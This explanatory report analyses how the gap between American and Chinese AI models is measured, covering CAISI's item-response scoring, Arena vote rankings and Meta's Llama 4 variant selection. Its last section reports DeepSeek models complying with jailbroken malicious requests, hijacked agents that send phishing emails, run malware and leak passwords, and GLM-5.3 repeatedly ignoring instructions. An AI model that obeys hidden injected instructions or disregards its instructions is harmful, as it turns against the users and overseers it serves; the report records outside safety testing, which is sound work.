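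V4 Pro's lower scores on unpublished tests are not, on their own, good evidence that DeepSeek tuned it to public ones. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, has the same profile, near the top on the older question-and-answer tests and far behind on the hard new ones. It scored within 3 points of V4 Pro on six of the eight benchmarks they share, including PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and lower on the other two, which are mathematics tests. CTF-Archive-Diamond is also public, since CAISI built it from 285 challenges on a training platform run by Arizona State University. The simplest explanation is that GPQA and the mathematics contests have become too easy to separate these models. The comparison doesn't rule out tuning by DeepSeek, because OpenAI might have tuned its small model to public tests too.

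### How CAISI combines the tests

CAISI merges all these results into one number per model with item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. The models are the students, and each benchmark task is a question. Model i has a capability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

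pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A program estimates the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record of passes and failures, so a task that only strong models solve gets a high δ. The method can also put models on the same scale when they took different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough.

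CAISI converts models' capabilities into points like chess Elo ratings. On this scale, a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. V4 Pro has 800 points, Opus 4.6 has 999 and GPT-5.5 has 1260, with 95% margins of 27 or 28 points each. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds on any task should be about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)).

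| V4 Pro's chance on a task | V4 Pro's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50% | 1 | 14 | 93% |
| 90% | 9 | 127 | 99% |

This works for a single task but not for a benchmark average. Suppose V4 Pro solves half of a benchmark's tasks 99% of the time and the other, much harder half 1% of the time, for an average of 50%. GPT-5.5 would solve nearly all the easy tasks and about 12% of the hard ones, for an average of 56%, not 93%. The more the tasks vary in difficulty, the smaller the difference in averages. Multiplying V4 Pro's odds on PortBench by 14 would predict a score of 92% for GPT-5.5, but it got 78%. PortBench also gives partial credit, so its scores aren't simple pass rates.

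The formula gives each model only one capability value, so a model with more points should have the better chance on every task. The table doesn't fit this well. Opus 4.6 is rated 199 points above V4 Pro, but V4 Pro scored higher on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests. Three of those four leads are only 1 or 2 points and could be due to chance. Still, a single number can't show that V4 Pro is relatively good at mathematics and relatively poor at hacking. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on a similar index, tries four abilities for each model instead of one, because some tests don't fit on a single scale of difficulty.

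CAISI chose the one-capability version because it was simple and predicted results well. The general approach has support from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. In its guidance on benchmark statistics, NIST tested related statistical models on results from 22 language models and found that estimating the difficulty of individual questions can give more precise results. In May 2026 CAISI promised fuller descriptions of its IRT method and of PortBench, but neither appears to have come out by early December.

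### From points to months

To express a gap in points as a length of time, CAISI plots each model's points against its release date and fits a straight line for each country. It counts only frontier models, those that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. The vertical distance between the lines is the gap in points, and the horizontal distance is the lag, the time China takes to reach a level American models have already reached. The lag in months is roughly the gap in points divided by the points the American line gains per month.

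CAISI rates V4 Pro level with GPT-5, so GPT-5 should score about 800 points. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5, which scored 1260, in April 2026. Scores therefore rose by about 460 points in eight months, or about 58 a month. At this rate, V4 Pro's margin of error of 28 points equals about half a month of progress. A similar margin for GPT-5 would raise the uncertainty to about three weeks. Random error is therefore minor, and the choice of tests matters much more.

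American progress was also uneven. If Opus 4.6 marks the American frontier in February 2026, that frontier rose by about 200 points in the previous six months and by about 260 in roughly the next two. A 100-point gain by a Chinese developer would have equaled three months of American progress in the first period, but less than one month in the second. A lag measured in months therefore depends on when American companies released their models, as well as on how good the Chinese model is.

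The lag can also stay the same while the gap in points grows. Suppose Chinese models always reach each American score eight months later. If American models gain 50 points a month, the gap is 400 points. If their pace rises to 70 points a month, the gap grows to 560 over the next eight months, while Chinese models remain eight months behind.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and described it as the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks, with a capability between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that the first claim was probably true. It rejected the second because GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well behind even the older Opus 4.6, which scored 60%. Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

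CAISI's results on the public SWE-bench Verified, like those on PortBench, are evidence against Z.ai's comparison. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 75.3% and Opus 4.8 at 87.1%, a 12-point gap with a standard error of 2.5. Z.ai's claim concerned the benchmarks it had chosen and a "similar token consumption", so it may hold under those conditions, but neither of CAISI's two software tests supports it as a general statement about coding.

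CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. That would put China's lag at six months, down from eight at the time of V4 Pro, although GLM-5.2 scored within about 2 points of V4 Pro on seven of their eight shared benchmarks. On the eighth, CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 7 points higher.

The drop in the estimated gap from eight months to six is weak evidence that China was catching up, because changes in the tests probably account for part of it. The 15 benchmarks behind the GLM-5.2 estimate leave out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's three weak spots, and include ExploitBench, a new hacking test. CAISI also went from five subject areas to four, so each remaining area counted for more. The uneven pace of American releases may explain the rest of the drop, since a small gain in points can equal several months of progress when releases are slow.

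CAISI fitted a separate scale for hacking, on which GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6, a model only four months older. Z.ai had published no cyber results to check. CAISI tested versions of the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, because refusals would have hidden the full extent of what the models could do. Ordinary customers of the American companies would get less help with hacking, so the practical gap is smaller than the one CAISI measured.

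### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. A week later, before Moonshot had released the weights, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model. The assessment covers only hacking, whereas Moonshot had made a broader and fairly careful claim. In *Import AI 465*, Clark quotes the company as saying that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models Moonshot tested.

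The two institutes used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and asks it to build the most powerful attack it can. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models scored 76.2% on average, compared with 32.2% for K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models reached the last stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 never reached it.

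The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most capable American models did so in six and seven. The network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a finished attack shows only that K3 can break into small, weakly protected systems.

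These results don't contradict Moonshot, whose claim was about a different set of tests. But K3 was close to the American models on Moonshot's tests and far behind them on these. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects the reason is that Moonshot tuned the model to popular benchmarks. The Decoder suggests another explanation, that Moonshot may have trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude, as an adviser to President Trump alleges. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so K3 would have had few answers about advanced hacking to learn from.

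Neither explanation has much direct support. GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern, as CAISI rated it level with a February 2026 model on hacking but with a December 2025 model overall. V4 Pro's results suggest a simpler explanation: a model can look level with the leaders on tests where every model scores about 90%, and fall well behind on a test where the best average is 76%. Running the rest of CAISI's benchmarks on K3 could have shown whether it was weak at hacking in particular or at hard tasks in general, but UK AISI and CAISI did not run them.

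### Objections to CAISI's method

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) attribute V4 Pro's large deficit to the same three tests and question each one. CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 Pro and estimated the rest with item response theory. Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard, by averaging over tasks.

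The three tests would make up half of the total score. CAISI gives its five subject areas equal weight, and divides each area's weight equally among its benchmarks. V4 Pro took only one hacking test and one abstract reasoning test, so each would count for 20%. PortBench, one of two software tests, would count for 10%. The three mathematics contests together count for another 20%, but they barely distinguish between models that all score above 90%.

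CAISI responds that it committed to its benchmarks beforehand and did not select them by their results. This rules out dropping a test because V4 Pro did well on it. It doesn't make the set neutral, because the 2025 evaluation had already shown that DeepSeek was furthest behind in software and hacking. But a government body concerned with security would want to test hacking in any case, and a test on which every model scores 95% does little to distinguish them. How much hacking should count in a measure of general capability is a matter of judgement.

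The objection to unpublished tests is harder to answer. CAISI can say that the questions in PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are uncontaminated only because outsiders haven't seen them, so DeepSeek can't check them for faulty tasks the way OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified. The objection applies less to ARC-AGI-2, because ARC Prize owns it and tests models itself. ARC Prize lists V4 Pro at about 60%, well above CAISI's 46%. The scoring rule may explain part of that difference, and ARC Prize may have tested a later version than the April preview. But CAISI applied its rule to every model, so the rule alone is unlikely to explain why V4 Pro scored 33 points below GPT-5.5.

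Brand and Lambert also object to the shared scaffold. CAISI runs every model in the same simple loop, in which the model reasons, uses a tool, sees the result and continues until it finishes or uses up its token budget. Developers train their models to work in richer coding programs such as Claude Code. As evidence that simple setups understate what models can do, Brand and Lambert cite Bun, a widely used programming tool that developers have moved from one language to another, changing a million lines of code. PortBench measures the same skill at a much smaller scale.

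CAISI says it uses a shared scaffold to make scores comparable, the same reason ARC Prize gives for its own. Better scaffolds would probably raise every model's score. Nobody has shown that they would raise the Chinese models' scores more, but Epoch AI's finding that scaffolds matter more for weaker models suggests that they might. Rerunning PortBench with each developer's preferred scaffold would show whether they do, but only CAISI can do that.

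The same token budget also costs more with some models than with others. In a separate study, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), one full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro. The extra attempts would be of much use only if V4 Pro sometimes gets past the step where it gets stuck.

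UK AISI and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's position on the cyber scale from ExploitBench alone. They acknowledge this and give K3 a wider margin of error than the other models. That margin accounts for chance variation from having only 41 tasks, but not for the possibility that K3 is better or worse at other kinds of hacking. The ranking of models does change from test to test. In CAISI's July assessment, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was 16.5 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and 5 points behind it on CTF-Archive-Diamond. K3's rank is fairly secure because its results on The Last Ones also put it between GLM-5.2 and the best American models, but its distance from them is much less certain.

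### Other estimates of the gap

UK AISI's study comes closest to an independent check of CAISI's cyber results. UK AISI tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks, of which 18 need only a general technical background and 8 need ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The closest matches were the same when UK AISI used all 96 tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens.

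On The Last Ones, a hacking test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. UK AISI concludes from these results that the best open models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. That estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. V4 Pro did worse on the same test than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models even when it came out, so V4 Pro must trail the best closed models by more than seven months on that test.

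UK AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has few. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. Even so, UK AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to Opus 4.6's, using largely different tasks. That agreement makes the four-month figure more credible than either result alone, although the two bodies work together. But Opus 4.6 came out before the large jumps in ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April, and UK AISI warns that open models may not repeat those jumps.

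Broader estimates also tend to be shorter than CAISI's eight months. Epoch AI's index, which is built much like CAISI's, estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, fits the statistical model to overall benchmark scores, while CAISI uses results on individual tasks. Brand and Lambert report that open models have trailed closed ones by three to seven months on Epoch's index since DeepSeek R1. Brand thinks the gap is smaller in practice, while Lambert thinks the true gap is larger. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data, gives an estimate of four to eight months.

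CAISI's chart also shows the American models' lead growing over time. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts this with Artificial Analysis's index, on which the gap has stayed roughly constant, and notes that a US government body probably has a political agenda. Even without one, the two charts could differ because they use different scales. Raising the success rate on a task from 50% to 56% adds about 42 points on CAISI's scale, while raising it from 90% to 96% adds 170. In an average of percentages, both gains count as 6 points. So as the leading models approach the maximum score on many tests, a steady gap in percentages can become a growing gap in CAISI's points.

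Percentages can also make a gap look very small. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, reports that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models 6% behind in June 2026, compared with 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. Such figures mean little without details of the tests used. In CAISI's table, V4 Pro scores 6% below GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond and 44% below it on PortBench.

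The estimates don't all compare the same groups. CAISI compares Chinese with American models, while UK AISI's cyber study and Brand and Lambert compare open with closed ones. The best open models are now mostly Chinese, so the groups overlap, but a strong open model from an American company would narrow the gap between open and closed models without affecting the gap between Chinese and American ones.

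An eight-month lag across CAISI's five subjects, a four-month lag in short hacking tasks and a 6% gap in average scores can therefore all be correct. Scores on tests that resemble a particular job are a better guide to whether a Chinese model can replace an American one for that job. CAISI's results suggest that V4 Pro was a close substitute for the best American models of April 2026 at answering science questions, but not at rewriting a program in another language.

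## Rankings built from public votes

Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by votes instead of an answer key. Visitors ask whatever they like, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Researchers mostly from the University of California, Berkeley, started it in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it later became LMArena and then Arena. A model's developer neither writes the questions nor judges the answers, so a ranking computed from these votes, called an arena ranking, is a kind of outside check. The widely repeated claim that the best American model leads the best Chinese one by only 2.7% comes from an arena ranking.

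### From votes to scores

Arena's software picks the two models, and the visitor can keep chatting with both before voting. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can choose either model, declare a tie or reject both answers. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues found that these votes agreed well with experts' judgements.

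Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the strength of every model from all the votes together. If models A and B have strengths ξ_A and ξ_B, the probability that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

CAISI's formula for tasks has the same form, with the difficulty of a task in place of the strength of an opponent. Arena multiplies each strength by about 174 and adds a constant, which gives scores like chess ratings. With scores R_A and R_B, the formula becomes

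P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 40-point lead gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.1)), an expected win rate of about 56%. A 100-point lead gives 64% and a 400-point lead 91%.

Two models' scores can be compared even if voters never saw the two side by side. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, its odds are 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to a 70-point lead. If B also wins 60% of its votes against C, A is about 140 points ahead of C and should win 69% of votes between them.

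Arena also calculates a margin of error for each score. In the ranking that Chiang and colleagues describe, a model ranks below another only if their margins don't overlap, so several models can share first place.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. In a launch announcement that Willison reproduces, the company wrote that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. That score put it in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. But the version that people could download was different. It ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, The Decoder (2025) reports.

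LMArena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version. That version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emojis, so Meta had probably tuned it to please voters. The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference between the versions, because many models had nearly the same score. The Decoder notes that even the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude Sonnet 3.7.

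Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta said it had been experimenting. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model for human preference. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit," according to The Decoder, which also reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving on bad terms to start his own company, but few outsiders could know as much about Meta's methods.

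Meta's score of 1417 was real, and the company did mention that it came from an experimental version. The score still overstated the performance of the model the public got, because that was a different model. OpenAI's o3 score on FrontierMath had been an overstatement for the same reason.

LMArena promised to tighten its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out the rules as of April 2026. The leaderboard lists only models that are publicly available or due for release within two weeks. For a model not yet released, the company must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. Under these rules, Meta could not have listed its experimental Maverick without also releasing it. The rules don't stop a company from tuning the model it releases to voters' taste.

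### Picking the best of 27 variants

Later in April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including the separate leaderboard for images, and that Google had tested 10. The site let companies enter unreleased models under anonymous labels, see the scores in private and release only the variant they preferred. The study covers 243 models and about 2 million votes. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a Canadian AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard.

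Picking the best of several scores tends to overstate performance, as with GPT-6 Astra's six results on ARC-AGI-3. If 27 variants are equally good, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above their true value, or about 20 points if the standard error is 10 points.

For a model facing equally good opponents, the standard error is roughly 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes. That comes to 11 points for 1,000 votes, the minimum that Arena now requires, and about 6 points for 3,000.

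In its reply to the study, Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points for a company that tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The rough formula gives 14 points, so Arena's estimate is plausible. Singh and colleagues got much larger gains from a simulation. They report about 50 points for 20 variants in their main text, but about 100 points for only 10 variants in their summary of the findings. Luck alone would produce a 50-point gain only if each variant had fewer than 200 votes. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily.

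Larger gains are possible if the variants really differ. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each measurement has a standard error of 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points, and the best of 27 will score about 45 points above the average variant. About 36 of those points are real and 9 are luck. (The figures are invented.)

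Arena argues that helping companies find their best variant is good, and that luck fades as new votes come in. If a model starts with 1,000 lucky votes that put it 20 points too high, 3,000 new votes will reduce the excess to about 5 points. The 36 real points would remain, but they measure how much Arena's voters like the answers. Maverick's emojis suggest that a company can improve that without making the model more capable.

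Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real site by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, and a 17-point difference is well within chance. Because scores vary this much by chance, a company that tested both copies privately and published only the higher score would have gained four places with the same model. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. That gap is slightly more than chance would usually produce, so voters probably preferred one version.

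The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues call it an unstated policy that a few large companies knew about, and they found no private tests by academic groups. Arena points out that in March 2024 it had published rules for testing unreleased models, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere itself since January 2025. But Arena promised that future rules would "explicitly state" that every company may test several variants, which suggests the old rules did not make this clear.

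The 2026 rules do make it clear. They also label a model's score as preliminary until it has received enough votes after release. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit each company to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal, so outsiders still can't tell how many variants a company tested before choosing one to release.

### Unequal access to votes

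Arena conversations are useful to developers because they show what voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of the contests. The highest daily figure for Reka, a small American company, was 3.3%.

Arena disputed these estimates, stating that open models made up 40.9% of the total, not the 8.8% in the study. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. The study's published figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%.

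Appearing more often in Arena gives a model's developer more material to train on, but does not in itself raise the model's score, because Arena's calculation corrects for how often it shows each pair. To estimate how much training on this material helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

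| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, did not improve. The training seems to have taught the model to answer Arena's kind of question without adding to its general knowledge. Arena objected that no people had voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues replied that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with those from human votes. That correlation might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena's data, so the experiment is better evidence that such training works than of how many leaderboard places a model would gain from it.

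Removing old models can also distort the ranking. The study counted 205 models that Arena had almost stopped showing, though only 47 were on its official list of retired models. In one of the study's simulations, model B usually beats model D on one type of question but loses on another. If Arena retires D before the second type becomes common, B keeps its earlier wins without being compared with D on the questions where D is better. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had retired 88% of open-weight models and 80% of closed ones, so open-weight models were somewhat more exposed to this problem. Arena now publishes a full list of retired models.

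These practices probably hurt Chinese companies more than American ones in early 2025. Meta, Google and Amazon, the three companies with the most private variants, were all American, and most leading Chinese models belonged to the open-weight group that received less data. The American lead on the leaderboard may therefore have looked larger than it was.

### Kimi K3's first place

On July 16, 2026, the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the model took first place on Arena's Frontend Code leaderboard, where people vote on web pages built by models. Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models* gives its score as 1,679, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618. K3 was the first Chinese model to lead that leaderboard, and its predecessor had ranked 18th. Ji and Pedone, in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, took the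 result as a hint that the gap between the two countries could be closing faster than expected.

K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 means voters should prefer K3's page about 57% of the time. Arena needs at least 1,000 votes to list a model, so it probably collected many of K3's votes before the launch, when Moonshot could still have been choosing between variants. It is not publicly known whether Moonshot tested more than one. Even the best of 27 equally good variants would usually gain only about 20 points from luck, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the lead.

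K3 also kept its position for at least several days. 0dev's *Kimi K3 Leads Front-End Development as Claude Dominates Arena AI Rankings* (2026), a short post on a small website, still lists it first in the week of July 20. On the overall leaderboard, K3 was 11th with 1485 points, and Fable 5 had 1508. At those scores, Fable should win about 53% of the votes between them, so the two were close despite being ten places apart.

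In June, another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had already topped a web design leaderboard on a different voting site, Design Arena, ahead of Fable 5, according to Gizmochina (2026). Voters on two sites had preferred Chinese models for this kind of work, which makes it less likely that K3's result was a quirk of one site.

Nobody appears to have challenged the votes for K3. The dispute was over how Moonshot had trained the model, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that American officials suggested sanctions over alleged theft. If the allegation is true, some of K3's quality came from American models, but voters still preferred its pages. The votes are also compatible with K3's poor results in the British and American hacking tests a week later, because voters can judge a finished web page's appearance and try its buttons, but most won't inspect the code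 for security flaws.

### The 2.7% gap

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that the performance gap between the United States and China has "effectively closed", with the top American model leading by 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena scores in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the lower score.

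That percentage means little, because zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Chiang and colleagues explain that adding the same number to every model's strength doesn't change the predicted win rates. Arena could therefore have added a different constant when it converted strengths to points, and the new scores would have fitted the votes equally well.

| Change to every score | Opus 4.6 | Dola-Seed-2.0 | "Gap" | Opus's expected win rate |
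|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 1.6% | 56% |
| None | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Subtract 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 8.4% | 56% |
| Subtract 1,400 | 103 | 64 | 61% | 56% |

The ratio between two ratings has no meaning, just as a day at 20°C is not twice as warm as one at 10°C. In Fahrenheit, the same days are 68 and 50 degrees. The difference in points, however, implies that voters can be expected to choose Opus's answer about 56 times in 100.

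Win rates also show the change over time more clearly. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. A 300-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 85%, so the drop to 56% is large. In February 2025, DeepSeek R1 was only 5 points behind OpenAI's o1, which gives o1 a win rate close to 50%. Chinese models have clearly caught up a great deal among Arena's voters, but most of that had happened by early 2025.

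The Next Web (2026) compares the 2.7% gap with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023. These figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier ones come from other benchmarks, where a percentage point is a share of the questions. By Stanford's method, the 2023 gap on Arena's scale was more than 30%, but that figure, like the 2.7%, depends on the scale's arbitrary zero.

Even an accurate win rate covers only the questions people ask on Arena. Singh and colleagues note that prompts can't exceed 12,000 characters, which rules out many long documents and large programs. On an easy question, two good models may both give a satisfactory answer, and the vote then depends on style or chance. The AI Index used scores with "style control", a correction for features such as length and formatting, so these alone are unlikely to explain Dola-Seed's result. But the correction doesn't make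 the questions harder, so a model can be close to the leader on Arena and still trail on difficult work, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did in CAISI's tests, where it was about eight months behind.

The AI Index warns, citing Singh and colleagues, that a model's place on the leaderboard may partly reflect adaptation to Arena, but many readers will have seen only the headline figure.

### The 3% gap

The gap of around 3% that China Daily reported in October 2026 comes from Bloomberg Intelligence. The article also cites Stanford's 2.7% without mentioning that the two figures come from different kinds of test, so a reader could easily think one confirms the other.

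The 3% gap between the top Chinese and American models is based on scores from LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks, not on votes. A report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for the best Anthropic model. The difference of 2.3 points is 2.8% of the higher score.

LiveBench scores run from 0 to 100, and zero means that a model got nothing right, so the gap can sensibly be expressed as a percentage. But that percentage depends on whether one counts correct answers or mistakes. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash lost 18.9 points to wrong answers, about 14% more than the 16.6 points the Anthropic model lost. When both models score above 80, the gap in correct answers will look small even if one model makes noticeably more mistakes.

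The comparison also uses only the best model from each country. V4.1 Flash was sixth on LiveBench, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. One new release can change the figure a lot. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg analyst who produced it, warned that such rankings shift.

Bloomberg's earlier figures show why its series and Stanford's can't go on the same chart. Bloomberg put the gap at 15% early in 2026 and 9% in May, while Stanford's figure for March was 2.7%. If the two series were combined, the gap would appear to more than triple between March and May, then shrink to a third of its May size by October.

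China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts China two to three months behind. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. These estimates also depend on the choice of tests, but a lag in months doesn't depend on where a scale's zero is set.

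## Safety scores tested from outside

A safety test measures whether a model helps people do harm, and whether it follows its instructions when an attacker or a conflicting goal interferes. Safeguards are meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a way of presenting a request that gets past them. Outside groups have run many safety tests on American and Chinese models, but very few check a published score, because developers publish few safety scores.

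### What developers publish

For its 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI looked at seven well-known models and recorded which of nine capability benchmarks and nine safety benchmarks their developers had reported. It counts fairness and factual accuracy as part of safety.

| Model | Country | Capability benchmarks reported | Safety benchmarks reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 8 | 1 |
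| Gemini 3 | US | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | US | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | France | 3 | 1 |

Together the companies reported 36 of 63 possible capability results and 5 of 63 safety results. DeepSeek, Google, Meta and xAI, the maker of Grok, reported no safety results. Stanford HAI points out that companies do test safety internally. But they rarely publish the results on shared benchmarks, so outsiders can't compare or repeat them.

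When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published no results on hacking skills, agent security or safeguards, according to CAISI. It published more about GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks while it strengthened its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also gave a score on ExploitBench. Both scores measure how good the model is at hacking, and neither shows whether its safeguards work or whether it follows instructions. In October the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

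American companies differ widely too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade AI companies, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. This category covers testing for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders test. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed. None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks a company looks for and what it will do if it finds them.

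These grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so they are a poor guide to how the models behave. The current harms category includes results from outside safety benchmarks, and there Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C−, ahead of Meta (D−) and xAI (F). But that category also covers privacy and military use, so it doesn't measure only model behaviour either.

### DeepSeek's weak safeguards

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek included openly malicious requests. NIST reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of them when testers used a common jailbreak. The American reference models complied with 8%.

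CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for a user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow the attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. The ratio alone doesn't show how often agents were hijacked, since rates of 12% and 1% would give the same ratio as rates of 96% and 8%.

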